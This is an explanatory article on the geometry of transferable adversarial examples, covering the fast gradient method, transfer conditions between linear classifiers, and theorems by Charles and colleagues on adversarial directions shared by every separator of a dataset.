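# Shared adversarial directions and similar decision boundaries: the geometry of transferable adversarial examples

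## Adversarial examples, transfer and decision boundaries

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

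Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example computed against one model also fools other models trained for the same task. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first drew wide attention to adversarial examples in deep networks with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and found that the examples transferred between networks of different design and between networks trained on different parts of the data. Transfer matters for security because it lets attackers target a model without the full access to its internals that a white-box attack requires. They can train a substitute, attack it, and try the resulting examples on the real system, which is one form of black-box attack.

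Some explanations for transfer are geometric. Models that learn the same task may divide the input space in similar ways, so a change that moves an input across one model's decision boundary tends to move it across another's.

### Inputs, boundaries and distances

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions by label, and its decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes.

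The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, one per input coordinate, and $b$ is a learned constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The boundary is the flat surface where the score equals zero, and the weight vector $w$ stands perpendicular to it.

The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary depends on the direction of travel, and a path parallel to the boundary never reaches it. The shortest distance $m$ is $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Along a unit vector $d$ that leads towards the boundary, the distance is $|f(x)| / |w \cdot d|$, which is never shorter than $m$. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, the shortest distance is 10/5 = 2, while the distance when only the first coordinate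 changes is 10/3, or about 3.3.

Neural networks have curved or creased boundaries, and no such formula covers them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes DeepFool, an algorithm that treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps to that flat approximation, and repeats until the label changes. A cruder method is to move in small steps along a fixed direction until the label changes.

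The literature mostly uses two norms to measure how much an adversarial example differs from the original input. The l2 norm of a change is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly for the same change. If every one of 784 pixels moves by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the l-infinity norm is 0.25 and the l2 norm is 0.25 × √784 = 7. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

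Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Goodfellow's (2016) lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, show three changes to a clean example, each with an l2 norm of 3.96. One turns the image into a member of another class, one adds random noise that leaves the class unchanged, and one turns the image into something that belongs to no class. Goodfellow adds that 3.96 is small and that researchers typically allow 7. A norm budget is therefore a convention for comparing attacks and doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

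### The fast gradient method

Most experiments on the geometry of transfer use the fast gradient method, an attack that takes little computation. Training a classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that is large when the model gives input $x$ a label other than the true label $y$. The fast gradient method instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. It needs only the gradient $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, the rates at which the loss changes with each input coordinate.

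For a budget in the l-infinity norm, every coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker pushes each one by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

This version is the fast gradient sign method. For an l2 budget, the attacker takes a step of length ε along the gradient itself:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x, y)\|_2}$$

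Both formulas treat the loss as linear in the input near $x$. For a neural network this is an approximation, and a single step may fail to change the label. For a two-class linear classifier trained with logistic loss, the step directions are exact because the gradient always points along $w$ or directly against it. The l2 version therefore moves the input along the shortest path to the boundary, and the sign version increases the loss as much as the l-infinity budget permits.

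Linear classifiers also show why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. The sign version shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is $\varepsilon a n$ for $n$ weights of average magnitude $a$. The shift therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With the same ε, they obtained an 89.4% error rate on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They took this as evidence that neural networks also behave in a largely linear way.

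Random noise of the same size does much less harm. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/28 with any fixed direction, so a random step of length 5 moves only about 0.18 along the gradient.

### Source, target and transfer rate

In a transfer experiment, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a source model and then tries it on a target model. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source that also fool the target, and it depends on which inputs are counted. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) count an input only if both models classified the original correctly and the changed version fools the source. Suppose two models are both right on 9,700 of 10,000 test images, the attack fools the source on 9,000 of those, and 6,300 of the 9,000 also fool the target. The transfer rate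 is then 70%.

Without the filter, the target's ordinary mistakes would count as transfer, and the attack's failures on the source would lower the transfer rate. But because the filter drops those failures, an attack that rarely works on the source can still have a high transfer rate, so the rate means little unless reported with the attack's success rate on the source.

Swapping the source and target networks can change how well adversarial examples transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary maxout network with one whose training included adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Examples computed on the ordinary network produced a 19.6% error rate on the defended one, while examples computed on the defended network produced a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. These are plain error rates without the filter, but the gap is wide enough to show that the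 direction of transfer can matter.

### The models and the two datasets

The geometric studies compare several types of model, including logistic regression, support vector machines and quadratic models. Logistic regression and support vector machines both separate two classes with a flat boundary. In its strict form, a support vector machine picks the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, while logistic regression minimises a smooth loss over all the training points. A quadratic model computes $f(x) = x^\top A x + b$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix of weights, so its score depends on products of pairs of pixels and its boundary can curve.

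A ReLU network passes the input through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero. The whole function is therefore piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at creases. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs. All these models can be written as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ maps the input to features and a linear classifier acts on them. For a linear model, $\phi$ leaves the input unchanged, and for a neural network, $\phi$ is every layer except the last.

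Tramèr and colleagues chose two datasets on which very different kinds of model reach high accuracy, so that disagreement between models would not simply reflect one of them being poor. One of them, MNIST, contains handwritten digits in ten classes, stored as 28-by-28 greyscale images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Some experiments use only the 3s and 7s as a two-class problem. The argument for allowing perturbation budgets as large as 0.25 per pixel is that most pixels are close to fully ink or fully blank, so people can still read the perturbed digits.

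DREBIN is a collection of Android applications, some of them malware, each represented by about 500,000 yes-or-no features. Tramèr and colleagues used a balanced subset and kept the 1,000 features that mattered most for classification, and their models exceeded 94% accuracy on it. An attack flips features, so the attacker has to round each value back to 0 or 1 after a gradient step. Flipping ten features at random left the models' error rate the same as on clean data. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that an altered program would still run as malware, so the DREBIN results are better evidence about the classifiers' geometry than about working attacks.

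### Isolated pockets or wide regions

Early papers disagreed about the shape of the set of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie very close to almost every test input, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is right on every irrational number but wrong on every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test, even though every test number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The same paper objects that nobody had explained how training would produce such a strange rule.

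Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that adversarial examples should fill broad regions. If a network is roughly linear around an input, any change with a positive dot product with the gradient will raise the loss, and a large enough step will change the label. To test this, they moved an image of a 4 along the fast gradient direction and recorded the network's scores at each step. Beyond a certain step size, the network kept giving the wrong label over a long, unbroken range of steps. This test covers only one line through one image. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the argument in a 2016 book chapter, which Tramèr and colleagues cite for the finding that the adversarial region has at least two dimensions.

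Later work mostly adopted this second view while keeping part of the first. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) summarises the position as one in which adversarial examples occupy high-dimensional, contiguous regions that lie close to the natural data but have low probability under it. A region can be solid and many-dimensional even if natural images and random noise almost never fall inside it. Szegedy and colleagues call adversarial examples dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily near every point, whereas later authors use "dense regions" to mean solid ones, with no correctly classified gaps inside.

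If adversarial examples lay in small, isolated pockets, two networks with different starting weights and training data would have pockets in different places, and an example that fooled one network would be unlikely to fool the other. If they instead fill broad regions, examples can transfer wherever the two networks' regions overlap. A substantial overlap is more likely when each region spans more directions, and Tramèr and colleagues estimate that two of their MNIST networks share about 25 such directions. Broad regions also fit the observation, already seen in the 2013 experiments, that larger perturbations transfer more often than minimal ones.

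Overlap alone does not explain why different models often agree on the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. They generated adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier (logistic regression for many classes) and a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near points it has learned. When an example fooled both the maxout network and the softmax classifier, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the radial basis function network was 54.3%. This difference fits the conjecture, though they accepted that the conjecture leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

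### The hypothesis and three claims it can hide

Tramèr and colleagues state the idea in its strongest form, hypothesizing that if two models both have low error on a task and are both easy to fool with adversarial examples, then adversarial examples made on one will transfer to the other. If this were true in general, no model could resist black-box attacks without also resisting white-box attacks. They prove a form of the hypothesis for simple models under certain conditions on the data, but also build an altered version of MNIST on which it fails. The hypothesis is informal, since it doesn't specify an attack, a limit on perturbation size or a transfer rate that would count as success.

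Discussions of transfer often conflate the claims that an attack on model A also fools model B, that some perturbation fools both, and that the two models' decision boundaries are close. Suppose we move from an input in a fixed direction, and model A's answer changes at distance $m_A$, model B's changes at distance $m_B$, and neither changes back further on. A step of length ε in that direction fools both models when ε exceeds both distances.

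Whether an adversarial example made for model A also fools model B depends on the attack, which chooses the perturbation direction using A alone. For one pair of fully connected MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found that the fast gradient method transferred 95% of the time. Another attack, which solved an optimisation problem inside the small region where the source network is exactly linear, fooled the source on 93% of test inputs but transferred only 17% of the time.

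A weaker claim is that some perturbation within the budget fools both models, even if nobody could find it by looking at A. This can be true even when transfer fails completely. In the altered MNIST, neither model's adversarial examples fool the other, but adding the two perturbations together fools both. The budget matters because without a limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a 7 and change both models' answers, which would show nothing about their weaknesses.

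The claim that the boundaries are close means that the gap $|m_A - m_B|$, which Tramèr and colleagues call the inter-boundary distance, is small. If $m_A$ is 2 and $m_B$ is 2.3, an attack that stops just past A's boundary fails on B, and one that goes slightly further succeeds. With a small gap, an attack that fools A therefore needs at most a little more perturbation to fool B. Transfer can occur even when the gap is large. If $m_A$ is 3 and $m_B$ is 0.5, every successful attack on A in that direction also fools B, although the boundaries are 2.5 apart. The gap can differ between directions at the same input, so two boundaries that nearly coincide along A's gradient may be far apart in other directions.

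## Transfer between linear classifiers

For two linear classifiers, simple geometry gives the exact conditions under which an attack on one also fools the other. Because the decision boundaries are flat, only the angle between them, the input's distance to each and the maximum perturbation size matter. The same conditions apply to neural networks only to the extent that the networks are close to linear around the input.

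### The condition on angle, distance and budget

Take two linear classifiers that both correctly label an input $x$ as positive. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be unit vectors perpendicular to their boundaries, each pointing to the positive side, let θ be the angle between them, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shortest distances from $x$ to the two boundaries. The best l2 attack on model 1 with budget ε heads straight for model 1's boundary and ends at $x - \varepsilon n_1$. The distances that remain are then

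$$m_1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for model 1}, \qquad m_2 - \varepsilon\cos\theta \quad \text{for model 2.}$$

A negative value means that the input has crossed. The attack therefore fools model 1 when $\varepsilon > m_1$, and it fools model 2 only if

$$\varepsilon \cos\theta > m_2 .$$

This derivation ignores the limits on pixel values, which can shorten a step when the input is an image.

Suppose both distances are 1.5. An attack of size 5 along $n_1$ fools model 2 when cos θ is above 0.3, which allows any angle up to about 72 degrees. If the attacker instead stops just past model 1's boundary, the attack is barely larger than 1.5, so it fools model 2 only if cos θ is almost 1. At 60 degrees, model 2's boundary lies 3 units away along $n_1$, twice as far as model 1's. An attack of size 2 therefore fools model 1 but not model 2, even though model 2 is no more robust.

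Attacks that use the whole budget should therefore transfer better than attacks that use as little of it as possible. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) call these maximum-confidence and minimum-distance attacks. They describe the advantage of high-confidence attacks as widely acknowledged and use only those in their evasion experiments. They also name three factors that affect transfer: the size of the target's input gradient, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variance of the loss that the attacker optimises on the source. The first two appear in the linear condition, which with unnormalised weights $w_2$ is $\varepsilon \|w_2\|_2 \cos\theta > |f_2(x)|$, where $\|w_2\|_2$ is the size of the target's gradient and $\cos\theta$ is the alignment. The variance term concerns how erratic a complex source model's loss can be, and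 it has no counterpart once both classifiers are fixed and linear. In experiments with digits, Android malware and faces, on both linear and nonlinear models, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks from better-aligned sources transferred more successfully.

The angle between the two models' weight vectors is the same for every input, but the distance to model 2's boundary varies. At 60 degrees and a budget of 5, the attack on model 1 fools model 2 on exactly the inputs within 2.5 of model 2's boundary. The transfer rate between two linear models therefore depends on both the angle and how the test inputs are spread around the target's boundary.

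Swapping source and target leaves the angle unchanged but can change the outcome. If $m_1$ is 3 and $m_2$ is 0.5, again at 60 degrees with a budget of 5, the attack on model 1 moves the input 2.5 units towards model 2's boundary and crosses it. The attack on model 2 moves the input 2.5 units towards model 1's boundary and does not cross it. A model whose boundary lies far from the data is hard to attack from any source. This may partly explain why Goodfellow and colleagues measured less transfer to their adversarially trained network than from it, though their networks were not linear.

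Two random directions in MNIST's 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of 1/28. If the two classifiers' normals were unrelated, an attack would need a budget of about 42 to cover a target distance of 1.5, but changing every pixel from fully blank to fully inked moves an image by only 28. Transfer between linear classifiers at realistic budgets therefore requires normals that are much closer together than random ones.

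### The same condition as a loss

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same geometry from the defender's side. They ask whether an institution whose deployed model is attacked could, instead of retraining, switch to another model in the Rashomon set, which contains all models that perform within a small tolerance of the best one.

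For linear models without a constant term, they attack the best model $\hat w$ with an l2 budget η and compute the loss of any other model $w$ on the attacked data. The attack lowers the score that $w$ gives to the correct class, on every input, by

$$\eta \, \|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat w).$$

With the exponential loss and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the loss of $w$ by exactly $e^{\eta\cos\theta}$. At η = 1, the factor is 2.7 for an identical model, 1.6 at 60 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, where the attack has no effect. Hsu and colleagues prove that the relative increase in loss is larger when the angle to the attacked model is smaller. The sentence after their main theorem mistakenly links a larger angle to a faster rise in loss, but the formula and both corollaries are correct.

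They also prove that, of two models, the one at the larger angle has the lower loss once the budget is large enough. At small budgets it may do worse, because it may have started with smaller margins. Having many near-optimal models does not help if they differ only by sliding the boundary parallel to itself, because every angle is then zero and the attack moves the input directly towards all of their boundaries. Hsu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in sparse decision trees, where the trees that disagreed with the attacked tree on the largest share of inputs kept the most accuracy.

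### Attacks limited per pixel

The cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$ describes transfer under the l2 norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) gives the best attack direction against a linear classifier for any lp norm, and for the l-infinity norm its formula reduces to the fast gradient sign method. The l-infinity attack on model 1 therefore subtracts $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_1)$ from a positive input, which lowers model 2's score by $\varepsilon\, w_2\cdot\mathrm{sign}(w_1)$.

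A transfer condition follows from this. Let $a$ be the share of model 2's total absolute weight that sits on coordinates where the two models' weights have the same sign, and let $m_2$ now be the l-infinity distance to model 2's boundary. If no weight is zero, the attack on model 1 fools model 2 when

$$\varepsilon\,(2a - 1) > m_2 .$$

With a budget of 0.25 and a distance of 0.1, the attack transfers only if the signs of the source and target weights agree on more than 70% of the target's total absolute weight. Disagreement on coordinates where the target's weights are close to zero barely weakens the attack.

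Unlike the cosine, this measure of agreement is not symmetric. For example, if model 1 has weights (10, 1) and model 2 has weights (1, −10), their normals are perpendicular, so an l2 attack on either one leaves the other's score unchanged. A sign attack on model 2 moves the input by −ε in the first coordinate and +ε in the second. This lowers model 1's score by 9ε, nearly as much as the 11ε from a sign attack on model 1 itself. A sign attack on model 1 lowers both coordinates by ε, which raises model 2's score by 9ε and moves the input further onto the correct side of model 2's boundary.

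### The cheapest perturbation that fools both

An attacker who can see both linear models does not have to aim at one and hope. The cheapest l2 perturbation that brings an input to both boundaries has a closed form, and any slightly longer step in the same direction fools both. When both distances equal $m$, the best direction is the one halfway between the two normals. It makes an angle of θ/2 with each of them, so a step of length $t$ covers $t\cos(\theta/2)$ towards each boundary, and the step needed is

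$$t = \frac{m}{\cos(\theta/2)} .$$

No shorter step reaches both boundaries. A perturbation δ that reaches both must satisfy $n_1\cdot\delta \le -m$ and $n_2\cdot\delta \le -m$, and adding these inequalities gives $(n_1+n_2)\cdot\delta \le -2m$. Since $n_1+n_2$ has length $2\cos(\theta/2)$, δ must be at least $m/\cos(\theta/2)$ long.

The formula gives a finite value at every angle below 180 degrees. At 180 degrees the two normals point in opposite directions, so any step towards one boundary leads away from the other. The table compares the two kinds of attack for distances of 1.5.

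| Angle between the normals | Budget at which an attack on model 1 also fools model 2 | Budget at which some perturbation fools both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30° | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 60° | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 80° | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 90° | none | 2.1 |
| 120° | none | 3.0 |
| 170° | none | 17.2 |

If the input is the same distance $m$ from both decision boundaries, the best attack on one model transfers to the other when $\varepsilon\cos\theta > m$, and a joint perturbation exists when $\varepsilon\cos(\theta/2) > m$. The largest angle that permits a joint perturbation is therefore exactly twice the largest angle that permits transfer. With a budget of 5, these limits are about 145 and 72.5 degrees. At angles between them, a single perturbation within the budget fools both models, but the best attack on either model alone does not transfer to the other.

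When the distances differ, say $m_1 > m_2$, a minimal attack on model 1 may already be enough. It reaches model 2's boundary whenever $m_1\cos\theta \ge m_2$, and the joint perturbation then costs no more than $m_1$. Otherwise the cheapest perturbation ends where the two boundaries meet, and its length is

$$\frac{\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 - 2m_1m_2\cos\theta}}{\sin\theta}.$$

Suppose an input lies at distance 2 from the decision boundary of linear model 1 and distance 1 from that of linear model 2. The smallest perturbation that reaches model 1's boundary also reaches model 2's as long as the angle between their weight vectors is at most 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, reaching both boundaries takes a perturbation of length √5, or about 2.2.

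An attack aimed between two models can also fool neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag study randomised ensembles, a defence that picks one of several classifiers at random for each query. The usual test is a gradient attack on the average loss, whose gradient for linear classifiers is a weighted sum of their normals. Suppose two linear models have normals 120 degrees apart, the input is 1.5 from each boundary, and the attack budget is 2. An attack on either model alone succeeds, so it fools the ensemble half the time. A step of 2 along the halfway direction moves the input only 1 unit towards each boundary and fools neither model. If the weighted normals cancel out, the attack doesn't move the input at all. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this averaged attack can miss an adversarial perturbation that exists. They propose an attack that goes through the classifiers in turn, adjusts the perturbation to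 fool each, and keeps the change if the average accuracy does not rise. Under this attack, randomised ensembles of deep networks that had looked more robust than a single adversarially trained network turned out to be less robust.

With more than two models, the length of the shortest perturbation that fools them all depends on the angles between all of their normals. If $k$ normals are mutually perpendicular and the input is at distance $m$ from every decision boundary, this length is $m\sqrt{k}$, so five models at distance 1.5 require about 3.4. When no perturbation within the size limit fools every model, an attacker can still choose at random among several perturbations. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) tests this on MNIST with sets of five linear support vector machines, each with nonzero weights on only a random subset of the pixels. The size limits lie between the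 smallest and the largest margin, at 2.3 for telling 0s from 1s and 1.3 for the digits 0 to 2. The attack algorithm, based on multiplicative weights, runs in rounds and ends with the optimal randomised attack. Several rounds gave clearly better perturbations than one.

### A direction that is adversarial for every separator

The transfer condition takes the angle as given. A limit on the angle has to come from the training data, which separately trained models share. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) studies how the data constrain every linear classifier that fits them. It also covers two-layer ReLU networks and includes an experiment on MNIST.

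Charles and colleagues call a direction $v$ adversarial for a classifier at a correctly classified point if moving far enough along $v$, with no limit on the distance, changes the label. For a linear classifier and a positive point, every direction that lowers the score is then adversarial, which covers half of all directions. Two linear classifiers that separate the same data can still have normals that are not adversarial for each other, and they draw such a pair at the start of their paper.

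The central object is the max-margin classifier, the strict form of the support vector machine. Write its unit normal as $w^*$, its constant as $b^*$ and its margin, the distance to the nearest training points, as $\gamma^*$. Each training point $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Lemma 3 of the paper is a standard fact about this classifier. There are numbers $\alpha_i \ge 0$, one per training point, such that

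$$w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0 .$$

Only the points nearest to the boundary, the support vectors, have a nonzero $\alpha_i$.

Under Theorem 4, the direction $-y\,w^*$ is adversarial at every training point $(x, y)$ for every linear classifier that separates the training set. To prove this, take any such separator with unit normal $w$ and constant $b$. It labels every training point correctly, so $y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) > 0$ for all $i$. Because the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero, the constant $b$ drops out:

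$$w\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w\cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w\cdot x_i + b) > 0 .$$

Moving a training point by $-c\,y\,w^*$ lowers its score for the correct class by $c\,(w\cdot w^*)$. Since $w\cdot w^*$ is positive, a large enough $c$ changes the predicted label.

The proof can be read geometrically. The $\alpha_i$ of the positive points and those of the negative points have the same total, so $w^*$ points from a weighted average of the negative points to a weighted average of the positive points. Every separator puts these averages on opposite sides of its boundary, so its score rises along $w^*$. The same argument works for the direction from any negative training point to any positive one, and the max-margin normal is special only because its guaranteed step is the smallest.

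A dataset of three points shows how this differs from transfer. Let (1, 0) and (1, 5) be positive and (−1, 0) be negative. The max-margin boundary is the vertical axis, with normal (1, 0) and margin 1. A line through the origin whose normal makes an angle θ with (1, 0), measured anticlockwise, separates the points for any θ between about −11.3 and 90 degrees. The separators at −11 and 89 degrees therefore both classify the data perfectly, but their normals are 100 degrees apart. An l2 attack on one moves points farther onto the correct side of the other's boundary, so it doesn't transfer at any perturbation size. Moving a positive point far enough to the left still fools both, as Theorem 4 implies.

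### How far the step has to go

Theorem 5 adds a size. If a separator has margin $\gamma_h$, meaning that its nearest training point lies at distance $\gamma_h$ from its boundary, then every training point satisfies $y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge \gamma_h$. Putting this stronger inequality into the proof gives $w\cdot w^* \ge \gamma_h\sum_i\alpha_i$. A step of length $c$ along $-y\,w^*$ therefore changes the label of any correctly classified point $x$ if

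$$c > \frac{y(w\cdot x + b)}{\gamma_h \sum_i \alpha_i}.$$

The sum in the denominator has a simple value, although Charles and colleagues do not use it. Support vectors lie exactly $\gamma^*$ from the max-margin boundary, and all other points have $\alpha_i = 0$. Since $w^*$ has length 1,

$$1 = w^*\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w^*\cdot x_i + b^*) = \gamma^*\sum_i\alpha_i ,$$

so the sum equals $1/\gamma^*$. Substituting this into the bound on $w\cdot w^*$ yields a further consequence that the paper does not state. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and

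$$\cos(w, w^*) \ge \frac{\gamma_h}{\gamma^*} .$$

The cosine of the angle between any separator's normal and the max-margin normal is at least the separator's margin divided by the largest possible margin. So if a separator has half of the largest possible margin, its normal is within 60 degrees of the max-margin normal, whatever algorithm produced the separator.

This inequality uses a property of the training data to bound transfer. Suppose an attacker trains the max-margin classifier on the same data and attacks it. If a point lies at distance $m_h$ from the boundary of a separator $h$, the resulting perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ also fools $h$ whenever $\varepsilon\,\gamma_h/\gamma^* > m_h$. The attacker does not need to know anything else about $h$.

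A similar bound holds between two separators that each have at least 90% of the largest margin. Each normal lies within 25.8 degrees of $w^*$, so the two are at most 51.7 degrees apart and the cosine between them is at least 0.62. An attack on one then fools the other once the budget exceeds about 1.6 times the input's distance to the other's boundary. If both have at least a fraction κ of the largest margin, the cosine is at least $2\kappa^2 - 1$. This bound guarantees some movement towards the other boundary only when κ exceeds 0.71. Below that, an attack on one may move the input away from the other's boundary, as with the two separators that are 100 degrees apart.

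### One size does not fit every separator

Charles and colleagues next consider the training point nearest to a separator's boundary. Its distance from the boundary is $\gamma_h$, which cancels in Theorem 5 and leaves $c > 1/\sum_i\alpha_i$, or equivalently $c > \gamma^*$. They conclude in Corollary 6 that, for every separator, a step just longer than $\gamma^*$ along the max-margin normal pushes some training point across the boundary. The size of this step depends only on the data.

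They then draw a stronger conclusion from the corollary, that one constant $c_S$ works for every separator and every training point. That does not follow, because the corollary covers only one point for each separator, and the three-point dataset is a counterexample. Take the separator through the origin at angle θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees. Its score at (1, 5) is $\cos\theta + 5\sin\theta$, and a step of length $c$ to the left lowers that score by $c\cos\theta$. The label changes only when

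$$c > 1 + 5\tan\theta ,$$

which grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

| Angle θ | Margin of the separator | Shortest distance from (1, 5) to its boundary | Step needed from (1, 5) along the max-margin normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 5.1 | 29.4 |
| 89° | 0.02 | 5.0 | 287 |

At (1, 0), a step just longer than 1 works for all four separators, as Corollary 6 states. At (1, 5), the shortest path to the boundary stays about 5 long as the shared direction becomes nearly parallel to the boundary. The dataset also shows that Theorem 5 and the cosine bound cannot be improved in general. The separator's margin is cos θ and the largest margin is 1, so the ratio of margins equals the cosine exactly, and the size in Theorem 5 is exactly $1 + 5\tan\theta$.

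Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) kept the erroneous remark word for word when they published the paper at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. They also claim in the introduction of both versions that universal perturbations exist for all separators of a dataset, with a size that depends only on the max-margin classifier. The error does not affect Theorems 4 and 5 or Corollary 6.

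A weaker version of the remark is true if we exclude separators with tiny margins. Let $D$ be the largest distance between a positive and a negative training point. A separator's boundary passes between any such pair, so no training point is further than $D$ from the boundary. Theorem 5 then implies that, at every training point, a step of length $D/\kappa$ along the max-margin normal fools every separator whose margin is at least $\kappa$ times the largest margin. In the three-point dataset, $D$ is about 5.4, so for $\kappa = 0.5$ the bound gives a step of about 10.8. The separator at 60 degrees, which has exactly half of the largest margin, needs a step of about 9.7 at the point (1, 5).

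### Independent training sets

Theorems 4 and 5 require both classifiers to get every point of one shared training set right. Theorem 7 drops this requirement. It covers two classifiers trained on separate sets $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$, each with $n$ examples drawn independently from the same distribution, and lets each classifier make mistakes. Charles and colleagues leave out the constant term $b$ for simplicity and assume that no input is longer than $R$. They make no assumption about the training algorithm itself, only three about the classifiers that come out of it:

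- the weight vector of each classifier has length at most $B$;
- the two training procedures are independent of each other;
- each classifier is right by a score of at least 1 on at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of its own training set.

Then, with probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, there is a set $S$ of training examples that both classifiers label correctly, and the max-margin normal of $S$ is adversarial for both classifiers at every point in $S$. From each training set, $S$ contains at least

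$$(1-2\rho)\,n \;-\; 2BR\sqrt{n} \;-\; 4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

examples.

The proof first uses each classifier's training performance, the limit on its weights and the size of the training set to bound its error rate on new data by about ρ plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows. The other classifier's training set is independent, so it counts as new data, and a concentration inequality turns the error rate into a count of correctly labelled points. Discarding the points that the other classifier gets wrong reduces this count by a further $\rho n$, which is why ρ appears twice. Both classifiers separate the remaining points, and Theorem 4 completes the proof.

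With $n$ = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 7,786 − 200·$BR$ examples from each set. At $BR$ = 10 it guarantees 5,786 points, a little over half of the training set. Once $BR$ passes about 39 it guarantees nothing. The same calculation for other sizes, still with ρ = 0.05, gives:

| Examples per training set | Guaranteed shared points in each set | Value of $BR$ at which the guarantee vanishes |
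|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 567 − 63·$BR$ | about 9 |
| 10,000 | 7,786 − 200·$BR$ | about 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 885,132 − 2,000·$BR$ | about 443 |

The product $BR$ compares the spread of the data with the classifier's margin. Confident points, those with a score of at least 1, lie at least $1/B$ from the boundary, so a small $BR$ means that they are far from the boundary relative to the size of the data. If the longest input has length 10, $B$ must be under 3.9 to keep $BR$ under 39, which puts 95% of the training points at least about 0.26 from the boundary. Scaling up all the weights brings more points up to the required score and so lowers ρ, but it raises $B$ by the same factor. $BR$ cannot be less than 1, because the confident points have scores of at least 1 and no score can exceed $BR$.

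Theorem 7 proves that a shared direction exists, but not that attacks transfer. The set $S$ and its max-margin normal depend on which points both classifiers get right, so an attacker who sees only one classifier cannot compute the direction from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the step. $S$ may include points that one classifier barely gets right, so that classifier's margin on $S$ can be tiny, and the step can become very long for the same reason as in the three-point dataset. In their conclusion, Charles and colleagues name a limit on the perturbation's size as a natural extension.

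### More than two classes

A linear classifier for several classes has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest score. Charles and colleagues reduce this to the two-class case by taking the difference $w_k - w_l$ between the weight vectors of two classes $k$ and $l$. This difference is the normal of a two-class linear classifier that separates the two, so Theorem 4 applies. Their Theorem 8 states that, for each class $k$, a single direction is adversarial at every training point of that class for every linear classifier that labels the training set correctly.

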